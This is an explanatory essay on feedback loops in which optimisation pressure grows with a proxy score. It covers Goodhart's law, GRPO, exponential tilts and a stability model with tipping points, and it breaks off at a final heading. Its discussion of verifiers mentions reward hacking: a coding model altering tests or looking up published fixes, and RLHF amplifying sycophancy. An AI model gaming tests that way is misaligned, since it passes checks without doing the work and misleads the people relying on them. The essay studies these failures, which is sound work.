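# Feedback loops in which optimisation pressure grows with the proxy score

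## Proxy scores, optimisation pressure and how training applies it

Machine-learning systems train on numbers, but what designers want from a system, such as a correct program or a useful answer, is rarely a number. Designers therefore pick something they can measure, called the *proxy score*, and train the system to raise it. What they want is called the *true objective*. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training favours higher proxy scores. In most research, an experimenter chooses a level of optimisation pressure, trains the system and looks at the result.

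Optimisation pressure can also increase with the proxy score. A system that scores better may then face stronger selection or larger updates, which raise its score further. This feedback loop, called an *escalation loop* here, has no established name or literature of its own. Relevant results are scattered across work on Goodhart's law, learning dynamics, self-training and reward hacking, and some of the steps connecting them are derivations rather than published findings.

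### A coding model and its tests

Software repair is a convenient example because its score is simple. A language model receives a broken program and a description of the fault, and writes a repair. A test suite then runs on the repaired program, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes this all-or-nothing reward as the conventional choice and also presents a denser one, the fraction of tests that pass. With either reward, the test suite is a *verifier*, an automatic check on the model's output.

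In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built such tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Their pipeline separates each repair from the tests submitted with it and returns the code to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code, but this doesn't guarantee that they match what the maintainers meant. The team found some tests that checked something unrelated to the stated task and others that counted a spelling mistake as the correct output.

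A verifier can therefore err by rejecting a good repair, in which case training discourages correct work, or by letting through an *accepted error*, an output that passes the tests but fails the true objective. The *error share*, q, is the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors. Some accepted errors are ordinary mistakes in cases the tests missed. Others come from *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that damage it. For instance, a coding model might look up the published fix or alter the tests.

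Training can also damage behaviour that the tests don't measure. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on debugging tasks with test results as its only reward. Every program in training had a bug. On 200 programs without bugs, the model left the code alone 30.8% of the time at first, and 20.5% of the time on average over the last three evaluations. This is only one model, and it did poorly from the start, but people want a debugger to leave correct code alone, and the reward didn't measure whether it did.

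In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In the regressional case, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal case, selection moves the system to where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal case, an intervention breaks the causal link between the measure and the goal. In the adversarial case, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The four often occur together, and they matter more as optimisation pressure on the proxy increases.

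### From a score to a changed model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. In reinforcement learning this distribution is called the *policy*, and training changes it by changing the model's parameters. The *reference policy* is the distribution that designers compare the trained policy against, usually that of the model before this stage of training.

The standard tool is the *policy gradient*. The training program draws outputs from the policy, scores them, and compares each score with a baseline such as the average. It then shifts the parameters so that outputs above the baseline become more probable and outputs below it less probable. In symbols, the shift follows the average of

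(r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y)

where r(y) is the reward for output y, b is the baseline, π is the policy, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes y more likely. A baseline that doesn't depend on the output leaves the average direction unchanged and can make the estimate much less noisy, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains.

Training is *on-policy* when it uses outputs that the current policy has just produced, so the current policy determines what the next update learns from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. One took all the answers from the starting model, and the other took fresh answers from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, but fresh answers worked clearly better later.

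*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that builds the baseline out of the model's own attempts. It has four steps:

1. Sample a group of outputs from the current policy for the same prompt. The paper used 64 per question.
2. Score every output.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*.
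4. Update the policy, making outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move further once a probability has shifted a set distance in the desired direction.

Suppose two outputs in a group of ten pass the tests and score 1, while the other eight score 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each passing output has an advantage of +2 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.5. If all ten pass or all ten fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO is a candidate for the feedback loop because the standard deviation it divides by changes with the pass rate.

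*KL divergence* measures how far repeated updates have moved a policy from its starting point, which serves as the reference policy. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's current probability to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the current policy favours outputs that the reference almost never produced. Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to this divergence times a coefficient β. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. Lambert reports that many later reasoning models were trained without the penalty, as training runs grew longer and rewards became less prone to over-optimisation.

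### Optimisation pressure as a tilt

The KL penalty gives optimisation pressure an exact meaning. Let training maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. Lambert derives the best possible policy in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise, namely the KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the reweighted copy:

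π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z, with λ = 1/β

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the policy is the reference, and as λ grows, outputs with high rewards take up more and more of the probability. (Symbols vary in the literature. Lambert elsewhere writes λ for the penalty coefficient, where a larger value means less pressure.)

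With a pass/fail reward the formula becomes very simple. If the reference policy passes the tests with probability p₀, the tilted policy passes with probability

p = p₀ exp(λ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

which is the same as multiplying the odds of passing by exp(λ). Start from a pass rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A pressure of λ = 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and brings the pass rate to about 6.9%. At λ = 5 the factor is about 148, and the pass rate is about 60%.

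Accepted errors get the same factor as good repairs. If a tenth of the reference policy's passing outputs are accepted errors, then a tenth of them still are at λ = 5. The error share hasn't moved. But accepted errors now make up about 60 in every 1,000 outputs where they used to make up one. (Real training need not hold the share constant.)

Successive tilts also add up, so tilting a reference policy with λ = 2 and then tilting the result with λ = 3 gives exactly the same policy as tilting the original with λ = 5. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round, so the setting for any single round can badly understate the total tilt.

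The formula describes where training would settle, which a finite run may never reach. Without a KL penalty, λ = 1/β is infinite and the ideal policy produces only passing outputs, but the actual policy depends on when training stops. GRPO makes β even less informative, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the units of the reward. So λ is the clearest theoretical definition of pressure, but β doesn't reliably indicate how much pressure a run applied.

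### Other measures of pressure

Researchers also measure optimisation pressure by the KL divergence itself, often called KL distance, or by the number of samples per selection. In *best-of-n* sampling, a program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Manheim and Garrabrant use a selection threshold c, which admits only the states that score at least c. The number of training updates is another measure, and the easiest to count.

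For a pass/fail reward and a reference pass rate of 1%, most of these can be calculated from one another. The table gives KL in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

| Pressure λ | Equivalent best-of-n | Pass rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 sample | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | about 7 samples | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 5 | about 91 samples | 60% | 2.1 |
| infinite (keep only passes) | no finite n | 100% | 4.6 |

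Even here the scales have little in common. Moving λ from 2 to 5 multiplies the KL distance by about 27, yet an infinite λ gives a distance of only 4.6 nats. The conversion also depends on the starting point. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, λ = 5 gives a pass rate of about 94%, but best-of-91 gives more than 99.9%, which corresponds to a λ of nearly 12. The same 91 samples amount to a much stronger tilt because the model was better to begin with.

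*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the disagreement in experiments that optimised language models against a learned reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The KL distance of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n if no scores tie, so even 60,000 samples give only about 10 nats. Pass/fail scores tie constantly, so the table's value for 91 samples is 2.1 rather than 3.5. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it.

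KL gave clean and predictable trends within one method, but Gao and colleagues judged it "an inadequate metric" for comparing methods, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour while adding little KL. They suggested the proxy score itself as another possible measure, and the two methods did look more alike on that scale. However, this doesn't help in studying a feedback loop, because if the score *is* the pressure, a rising score raises the pressure by definition. Inferring λ from the pass rate has the same defect. A claim that the score drives the pressure needs a measure of pressure that someone could, at least in principle, hold fixed while the score changes.

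Experiments usually hold the optimisation pressure, λ, fixed during each training run. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) define optimisation pressure as exp(−α), where α is the strength of a regularising term that keeps the policy from committing fully to the highest-scoring actions. They choose α, train, record the true reward, and repeat with another value. The score never affects the pressure, so this design doesn't test what happens when the score sets λ.

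## What counts as pressure that grows with the score

If a proxy score drives optimisation pressure, changing the score should change the pressure. One can test this by pausing a training process between two rounds, raising the measured score while holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the next round optimises harder. If it does, and if harder optimisation raises the score in turn, the process contains an escalation loop. This proposed definition borrows standard ideas about causes and feedback.

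Let S be the score after one round and λ′ the optimisation pressure in the next, so that λ′ = f(S, everything else). An escalation loop requires f to increase with S. It also requires pressure to raise the score, but nearly all training that works meets that condition.

An escalation loop needs feedback that strengthens the optimisation as the score rises. Engineers call a process *open loop* when its output has no effect on what happens next. Do the Math's *The Magic of Feedback* (2026) gives the example of threading a needle when one person holds the thread, another holds the needle, and neither may look, touch or communicate. Reinforcement learning isn't open loop, because the training program scores each output and corrects the policy, but it may correct with the same strength in every round. If the corrections grew stronger as the score rose, engineers would call that positive feedback,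 which also makes the sound grow louder when a microphone picks up its own speaker. If the corrections grew gentler as the score rose, the feedback would be negative.

### How to raise a score and hold the rest fixed

When an algorithm reads the score from a log, an experimenter can edit the log. Often, however, the score affects the next round only through the model's behaviour, so the experimenter has to swap in a higher-scoring model while keeping the prompts, tests, learning rate and schedule fixed. The new model should otherwise differ from the old one as little as possible. In theory, an exponential tilt does this well. For example, a tilt of λ = 0.81 raises the pass rate from 10% to 20% without changing the mix of outputs among the passes or among the failures.

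The experimenter must also choose a measure of pressure beforehand, because different measures can give different results. For example, a filter that keeps only passing outputs applies infinite pressure as measured by λ, whatever the pass rate. The KL divergence of the filtered outputs from the policy that produced them is ln(1/p) nats, where p is the pass rate. This is 2.3 nats at a pass rate of 10% and 0.5 nats at 60%. So as the score rises, the pressure stays constant when measured by λ but falls when measured by KL divergence.

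Whether pressure grows with the score can also depend on the starting score. GRPO needs both passes and failures in a group, so raising a very low pass rate gives it more to learn from, and raising a very high one gives it less. The feedback loop may therefore exist over only part of the range of scores.

### Rising scores without a loop

Constant pressure can produce a curve that looks like runaway growth. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 1%, and every round applies λ = 2 to the policy from the previous round. The pass rate rises to 6.9%, then 36%, 80% and 97%. The gain grows from 6 percentage points in the first round to 45 in the third because each round multiplies the odds of passing by the same number. The pressure doesn't depend on the score, since the third round would still have applied λ = 2 if someone had falsified the score after the second.

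A proxy can also fail badly under steady pressure. In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every dead rat. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that deliveries grew exponentially over the following months while the underground rat population seemed unaffected. The officials later paid one cent per tail, and some residents began to breed rats. The bounty did not have to rise with the number of rats for this to happen.

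Pressure that rises on a fixed schedule can be mistaken for a feedback loop. If a laboratory sets λ to 1 in the first week, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, pressure and score will probably rise together, but changing the score won't change the schedule. A laboratory that raises λ whenever the pass rate clears a threshold does have a loop, though its logs could be identical to the first laboratory's. An outsider would have to know the rule or intervene on the score to tell the two apart. The second case is still a loop if an engineer applies the rule after looking at a dashboard, provided the engineer counts as part of the process.

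The curves in Gao et al. and Karwowski et al. don't show a loop either, because falsifying the score at one setting would not have changed the next setting.

### Four routes from score to pressure

Pressure can grow with the score most directly through a rule in the training algorithm, such as GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Another algorithm might accept only outputs that beat the previous round's average, so every improvement raises the threshold. An experimenter can test such a rule by editing only the recorded number it uses.

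A higher score can also change what the learner samples, even if no rule depends on the score. Suppose GRPO draws 64 outputs per prompt and all prompts are equally hard. At a pass rate of 0.1%, only about 6% of groups contain any passing output. At 1%, about 47% do, so the better model gets a usable signal from nearly eight times as many prompts with the same settings. Another example is *ray interference*, a kind of plateau that can occur when success at one part of a task determines what data the learner gathers.

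Some methods compute the reward from the learner's own outputs, without an outside verifier, such as by rewarding an answer that matches most of the model's other answers. Training that makes the model more consistent therefore changes the reward as well as the policy. To test for a loop, an experimenter would swap in a more consistent model, keep the questions the same, and check whether the next update pushes harder toward the majority answer, because a higher average reward alone would not show that a loop exists.

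A model's outputs can also enter later training data. Suppose a developer mixes 10,000 human-written examples with every passing output from 10,000 attempts by the model. The model's own outputs make up 9% of the mix at a pass rate of 10%, and 37.5% at a pass rate of 60%. At the higher pass rate, the new model learns more from selected outputs, but the filter discards fewer attempts and so selects less strongly. The test therefore has to measure the combined result of these opposing effects. This process can continue across several generations of models, and the spread of goblin references in OpenAI's models is a possible example.

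### Patterns that strengthen themselves

A pattern can also reinforce itself while the score that training is meant to raise stalls. *Demons in Imperfect Search* (johnswentworth, 2020) illustrates this with a fable in which a ball rolling downhill stands for gradient descent. The ball follows only the slope beneath it, so a small bump can hide a steep drop. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, the one that prevails continues to steer it. Over time the ball ends up among the bumps that steer it most effectively, and their high walls keep it on a nearly flat path. The essay calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a *demon*.

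The fable leaves the mechanism vague. Later that month, DaemonicSigil (2020), in *Tessellating Hills*, built a version that anyone can run. It uses gradient descent to minimise this function:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε · Σⱼ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x)

The first term rewards progress along x₀ at a constant rate. Each *splotch* is a landscape of hills made from a few random waves, and it repeats every 2π in every direction. Each of the 16 splotches has its own coordinate, x₁ to x₁₆, that sets its weight. With ε = 0.0025, the seventh splotch has a weight of 0.025 at x₇ = 10 and 0.25 at x₇ = 100. If its ridges happen to divert the search toward larger x₇, its weight grows and it diverts the search more.

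All coordinates started at zero, and every step had the same basic length plus random noise. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of splotches began growing rapidly, and by about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a local valley.

Competition is supposed to distinguish a demon from an ordinary local minimum, but it isn't clear that the splotches competed. Daniel Kokotajlo asked what the difference was, and johnswentworth pointed to the selection among bumps. One reader of *Tessellating Hills* then got the same stall with a single splotch. DaemonicSigil worried at first that this ruled out selection, but tried other random seeds and found some, such as 1725, that produced no demon. The reply was that seed 1725 was a fluke, with ridges exactly at right angles to x₀, and that even there progress dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps.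 Perhaps the search simply gets stuck on the first ridge that isn't at right angles to its path.

That objection seems strong, because a stall with one splotch means that competition between splotches isn't necessary for a stall. Competition could still determine which splotch wins when there are 16, but testing that would require recording which splotches strengthened first and whether others displaced them. Another reader suggested that the fixed step length causes part of the slowdown, because once the walls are steep, most of each step goes into moving between them. But a further comment pointed out that each splotch also varies along x₀, so the splotches can oppose progress directly. DaemonicSigil accepted that the model is contrived and sheds little light on how common demons are.

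Whichever explanation is right, the toy model does not contain an escalation loop. Take x₀ as the score and raise it by 2π, leaving the other coordinates alone. Every splotch repeats after 2π, and the −x₀ term has the same slope everywhere, so the search faces exactly the same forces as before. The same is true if the score is −L. Raising x₇ by 2π, on the other hand, strengthens the seventh splotch. The loop runs from the splotch to its own coordinate and back, and it grows at the expense of progress on the score. (This is a deduction from the formula, not one of DaemonicSigil's findings.)

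The real-world examples in johnswentworth's essay should be judged separately. One is a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour and produces a growing surplus of males. Richard Ngo doubted that such a gene could keep spreading, since parents of females should do better once males are common. He then found the explanation in a gene that some mice carry on the male sex chromosome. It leaves twice as many copies of itself as its alternative does, even as females become rare. It could drive a population to extinction, but its advantage is constant, so the pressure does not grow with the score.

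The essay's example of managers comes closer. A company wants profit but tends to choose actions that look good to managers, and some of those actions change how it evaluates decisions, so that looking good matters more. This would be an escalation loop if improving a manager's ratings, with profits unchanged, gave that manager more power to rewrite the evaluations, so that the next round selected harder for looking good.

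Whether Kokotajlo's own example counts depends on how pressure is measured. EURISKO was a program by Douglas Lenat that discovered and rated rules of thumb. One rule inserted its name as the creator of other useful rules. The added credit would lead the program to use the rule more often, giving it more chances to insert its name. The example counts if pressure means how often the program applies the rule, but not if it means how strongly the program favours rules with high credit, because that preference never changed.

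### Competition for a proxy

Competition between people is another hard case, because the standard each person has to meet often depends on how well the others do. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated populations of typically 100 agents who compete on a proxy, as scientists compete on publications. Each agent has a level of effort, e, and a talent that makes effort cheaper. It also has a *practice angle*, θ, which determines how its effort divides between the proxy and the goal that society cares about. In the main runs the two lie 45° apart:

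proxy value = e · cos θ

goal value = e · cos(45° − θ)

An agent with an effort of 10 and θ = 0 produces 10 units of proxy value and 7.1 of goal value. At θ = 45°, the same effort produces 7.1 units of proxy value and 10 of goal value.

Each time step has three parts:

1. The agents, in random order, look at everyone's proxy scores and adjust their effort. They weigh the prospect of surviving, and an intrinsic wish to serve the goal, against the cost of effort.
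2. The program ranks them by proxy value. The level of competition, c, is the fraction who lose, so at c = 0.9 an agent must be in the top 10% to win.
3. Each loser leaves with a set probability, usually 0.1. The offspring of a randomly chosen winner takes its place and inherits the winner's practice angle with a small random change.

Braganza fixes both c and the probability of removal for each run. If every agent doubled its score, about 90 of the 100 would still be losers at c = 0.9, and about nine of those would be removed. Selection is therefore constant when measured by the fraction that survives, but its effects accumulate because agents with proxy-oriented practices win more often and pass those practices on.

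The score needed to survive changes because it is a percentile of the current scores. When other agents score higher, an agent near the threshold has to work harder to keep its rank, and its extra effort raises the threshold for everyone else. Braganza calls this a positive feedback loop. It passes the intervention test if pressure is measured by the threshold, as Manheim and Garrabrant measure it, or by the effort that agents put into the proxy. Effort in the model therefore escalates even though the strictness of selection stays constant.

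The effort loop limits itself because extra effort becomes more burdensome as effort rises, and because agents far below the threshold give up, which lowers the threshold and can draw others back in. In simulations of 100 steps, more competition increased the average proxy value only up to c ≈ 0.6, and the average goal value only up to about 0.4. Over 10,000 steps, practices settled at a similar point between proxy and goal at every level of competition. The angle between proxy and goal and the strength of the intrinsic motive determined that point, while competition affected how fast practices reached it.

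This result depends on giving the agents an intrinsic motive. The agents in an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath had no such motive, and their practices evolved until they served only the proxy. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) uses the term *lock-in* for a system that stays oriented toward a proxy even though its members widely recognise the harm. Lock-in can persist under constant pressure, so it isn't evidence that pressure grows with the score.

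John and colleagues describe something closer to such a feedback loop. They use *regulator* to mean any person, institution or process that rewards or selects agents by a proxy. Agents find new ways to produce more of the proxy, and the regulator responds by requiring more. John and colleagues call this arms race the *proxy treadmill*, a term from McCoy and Haig (2020). They call rising demands for the same proxy *escalation*, and changing the proxy or adding a new one *elaboration*.

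The main example comes from pregnancy. In primates and horses, mothers seem to have used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and over successive rounds they came to produce enormous amounts and mothers came to require that much. If this history is right, it counts as pressure that grows with the score, because higher output from embryos in general raised the amount that later embryos needed. However, the evidence consists of traces in genomes, not an experiment that raised the hormone and measured whether the requirement rose too.

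Addiction, as John and colleagues describe it, also fits the definition. Drugs that trigger dopamine strengthen the brain connections associated with using them, and those connections lead to more drug-seeking. A larger dopamine signal therefore creates stronger pressure to seek the drug later.

Machine learning may lack the opponent that an arms race needs. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, contrasts it with computer security, where a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none because attackers adapt. He argues that gradient descent doesn't change its tendencies to defeat a training technique. He accepts that users adapt after a model's release, and that a badly misaligned system could itself become an adversary. But an escalation loop can run through an algorithm or its data without any opponent. Designers can also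 act as the regulator by writing harder tests whenever a model passes the old ones. This is elaboration, because it changes the proxy, and it need not increase λ.

A regulator may find it hard to step off the treadmill while others stay on it. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank it lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. Sometimes a larger system limits the process. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from profit can go bankrupt, and natural selection can remove birds whose ornaments become too cumbersome. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest where regulators face few such constraints. They give no equation for how much a regulator raises its demands when scores rise, and whether the treadmill levels off depends on that amount.

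## A minimal model of the loop and when it is stable

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that part of an objective function can reinforce itself until it drowns out what the designer intended, and classed this as a special case of Goodhart's law, but did not say when it happens. Some escalation loops fade after a few rounds, some settle at a higher pressure, and some never settle. The small model below can distinguish these cases. It is new and unpublished, but it uses only standard facts about exponential tilts and repeatedly applying a function.

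Let S(λ) be the expected score after tilting the reference policy with pressure λ. Let Λ(S) be the pressure that the next round applies when the score is S. One trip around the loop is then

λₜ₊₁ = Λ(S(λₜ))

where t counts rounds. Every round tilts the same reference policy, so λ is the total pressure and not an addition to the previous round's. The reward and everything else stay fixed.

### The loop gain

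To see how much a little extra pressure raises the score, differentiate the tilted policy with respect to λ. The probability of output y changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − S). Multiplying by the reward and adding up over all outputs gives

S′(λ) = Σ r(y)(r(y) − S) π(y) = E[r²] − S² = Var(r)

The score rises with pressure at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. If all outputs score the same, the variance is zero and no amount of pressure can change the score.

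Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result while studying why training makes language models agree with users' false beliefs. Under weak pressure, the average of any measured behaviour shifts by roughly the pressure times the covariance between that behaviour and the reward. If the behaviour is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance. (They write β for the pressure, not for the penalty coefficient.)

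The *loop gain*, g, is how much one small unit of extra pressure adds to the pressure of the next round. By the chain rule,

g = Λ′(S) · Var(r)

Suppose the variance is 0.25 and each extra unit of score adds 2 to the next λ. Raising λ by 0.1 then raises the score by about 0.025 and the next λ by about 0.05, so the gain is 0.5.

A *fixed point* is a pressure that reproduces itself, with λ* = Λ(S(λ*)). Near a fixed point, each round multiplies any small deviation by about g. With a gain between 0 and 1, deviations shrink and the loop settles. With a gain above 1, they grow. A negative gain puts the pressure on alternate sides of the fixed point, in swings that shrink if g is above −1 and widen if it is below −1. The fixed point is therefore stable if g lies between −1 and 1. (At exactly 1 or −1, the answer depends on the curvature of the functions.)

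A stable loop still amplifies increases in pressure. If someone raises the pressure by a small amount δ in every round, the first round adds δ, the feedback adds gδ, then g²δ, and so on, for a total of δ/(1 − g). With a gain of g = 0.9, the pressure rises by a total of 10δ before it settles.

Escalation loops have positive gain by definition, so a single loop can't oscillate in this model. Oscillation comes from rules that weaken the pressure as the score rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that training programs often adjust the penalty coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target. When the policy drifts too far, such a rule raises β and so lowers λ. If the correction is too strong, it overshoots. For example, with a pass/fail reward, a reference pass rate of 1% and the rule λ = 8.1 − 7p, where p is the latest pass rate, the fixed point is near 50%. But the gain there is −1.75,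 and the pass rate ends up alternating between about 4% and 96%.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe the same kind of behaviour in models whose predictions alter their later training data. They summarise earlier work which proved that retraining converges when a number ρ is below 1, and gave examples that diverge when it is above 1. Like the loop gain, ρ is a product, combining how far the data move when the model changes with how sensitive the best model is to the data. In one example, outcomes are 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The model changes its data rather than the strength of its optimisation, so this isn't an escalation loop, but the same mathematics applies.

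Smaller steps cure this kind of oscillation. If a designer moves λ only half of the way to the value that the rule prescribes, each round multiplies a deviation by (1 + g)/2. For a gain of −1.75 that is −0.375, and the swings die out. In continuous time the steps become infinitely small:

dλ/dt = (Λ(S(λ)) − λ)/τ

where τ sets the speed. A small deviation grows or shrinks at the rate (g − 1)/τ, so every gain below 1 gives a stable fixed point, however negative it is. A gain above 1 remains unstable. Gradual adjustment can therefore prevent overshooting, but it only slows down an escalation.

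### Pass or fail

The simplest escalating rule is a straight line, Λ(S) = λ₀ + kS. The base pressure λ₀ applies at a score of zero, and k is the extra pressure for each unit of score. The loop gain is then k times the variance.

With a pass/fail reward, the score is the pass rate p and the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If k is below 4, the gain is therefore below 1 at every λ. The pressure prescribed for the next round then increases more slowly than λ, so the two are equal at only one value of λ. This fixed point is stable, and the loop converges to it from any start.

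Above k = 4 there can be three. Take a reference pass rate of 1%, λ₀ = 1 and k = 7, values chosen to illustrate the point, not measured in any training run. A rise of ten percentage points in the pass rate adds 0.7 to the next λ, which roughly doubles the factor by which that round multiplies the odds of passing. The fixed points solve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(1/99) + 1 + 7p

| Pass rate | Pressure λ | Loop gain | Stable? |
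|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 1.23 | 0.23 | yes |
| 53.2% | 4.72 | 1.74 | no |
| 95.7% | 7.70 | 0.29 | yes |

The middle one is a *tipping point*. A policy that passes 50% of the time drops to 48%, 44%, 37%, 26%, 15% and 7% over the next six rounds, and ends at 3.4%. One that passes 56% of the time climbs to 58%, 62%, 67%, 75%, 84% and 91%, and ends at 95.7%. Both runs use the same rule, tests and reference policy.

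A run that starts from the reference policy stops at 3.4%, far below the tipping point and barely above the 2.7% that λ = 1 would give with no feedback. A slightly better reference policy removes the tipping point, because three fixed points exist only for reference pass rates between about 0.54% and 2.2%. At 2.5%, only the high fixed point remains, and the run ends at 98.6%. At 0.5%, only the low fixed point remains, and the run ends at 1.5%.

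In the run that starts from 2.5%, the pass rate takes ten rounds to climb from 8% to 32%, then four more to pass 90%. The climb is slow near the point where the two missing fixed points would have merged, because each round there leads to almost the same pressure in the next. Someone watching the early rounds could easily conclude that the run was levelling off.

Raising the base pressure λ₀ has a similar effect, and it can be hard to undo. With the 1% reference policy again, as λ₀ increases slowly from 1, the pass rate rises gradually to about 17%, then jumps to about 98% when λ₀ passes 1.82. Lowering λ₀ to 1 again leaves the pass rate at 95.7%, because 95.7% is also a stable fixed point at λ₀ = 1. The pass rate drops back only when λ₀ goes below 0.37. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*.

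Economists have studied the same equation for people who influence one another's choices. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, extends a model by Brock and Durlauf (2001) in which each person chooses between two actions, and the appeal of one depends on how many others they expect to choose it. With one type of person and logistic differences in taste, the share m who choose that action satisfies

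ln(m/(1 − m)) = h + Jm

where h is the private appeal of the action and J is the strength of social influence. Replacing m with p, J with k, and h with ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + λ₀ gives the pass/fail loop, where p₀ is the reference pass rate. The equation is older than its use in economics, since *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* likens it to the Curie–Weiss equation and its multiple equilibria to those of the Ising model in statistical physics.

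Volpe proves that such a model almost always has an odd number of equilibria, and that if n of them are stable, at least n − 1 are unstable. The three fixed points in the table fit that pattern. Feedback in the economic model is strongest when many people are close to indifferent, and in the training loop it is strongest at a pass rate of 50%, where the variance is greatest. The rounds in Volpe's model test whether an equilibrium is stable, whereas rounds of training take place one after another, and a run may stop long before it reaches a fixed point.

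Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the closest published model in machine learning. It also tilts a fixed reference policy in every round by an amount that depends on the previous pass rate, but its rule comes from GRPO and is nonlinear. Mroueh proves that the pass rate converges from a close enough start if the function from one round's pass rate to the next has a slope between −1 and 1 at the fixed point. That slope is the loop gain derived above, p(1 − p) times the slope of the pressure rule, so the stability condition is not new for this case. The general version applies to any reward distribution and any smooth rule, so it can also cover scores that have no maximum.

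### Scores without a ceiling

Suppose the scores of the reference policy follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Tilting shifts the whole bell curve to the right without changing its width. The new mean is μ + λσ², the variance is still σ², and the linear rule gives

λₜ₊₁ = λ₀ + kμ + kσ²λₜ

The gain is kσ² at every pressure. If it is below 1, the loop has a single fixed point at (λ₀ + kμ)/(1 − kσ²) and always settles there. If it is above 1, the distance from the fixed point grows geometrically with each round.

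With μ = 0, σ = 1 and λ₀ = 1, the pressure rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, approaching 2, when k = 0.5. When k = 1.5, it rises from 1 to 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and 13.2, and both pressure and score increase without limit, which is called *runaway*. The fixed point still exists, at λ = −2, but a loop that starts at zero moves away from it.

An exponential distribution is more dangerous because high scores are more common. Let the density of a score r be a·exp(−ar) for r ≥ 0, where a is the rate at which the density decays. Tilting by λ replaces a with a − λ, so the average score is 1/(a − λ) and the variance is 1/(a − λ)². More pressure therefore raises the variance, which strengthens the loop. The average grows without bound as λ approaches a, and no tilted policy exists for λ ≥ a.

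Write u for a − λ, the remaining distance to that limit. A fixed point of the linear rule must satisfy

u² − (a − λ₀)u + k = 0

This has a real solution only if (a − λ₀)² is at least 4k, and the base pressure λ₀ must also be below a. When (a − λ₀)² is greater than 4k, there are two solutions. The gain is k/u² and the two values of u multiply to k, so the two gains are reciprocals of each other. The fixed point with the lower pressure is stable, and the one with the higher pressure is a tipping point.

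For a = 5, λ₀ = 1 and k = 3, the fixed points are λ = 2, with a gain of 1/3, and λ = 4, with a gain of 3. A loop that starts at 3.9 falls back to 2. One that starts at 4.1 goes to 4.33 in the next round, and the rule then prescribes 5.5, which is past the limit. Raising k to 5 removes both fixed points. Starting from the reference policy, the pressure goes through 2, 2.67, 3.14, 3.69 and 4.82, and the sixth round calls for 29.3. Runaway in the Gaussian case takes forever to reach infinity, while here the model breaks down after a few rounds, following a stretch in which the increases were at first getting smaller. (If the tail is heavier still, no positive λ gives a valid tilted policy, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies proxies with errors of that kind.)

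### Why a ceiling limits the loop

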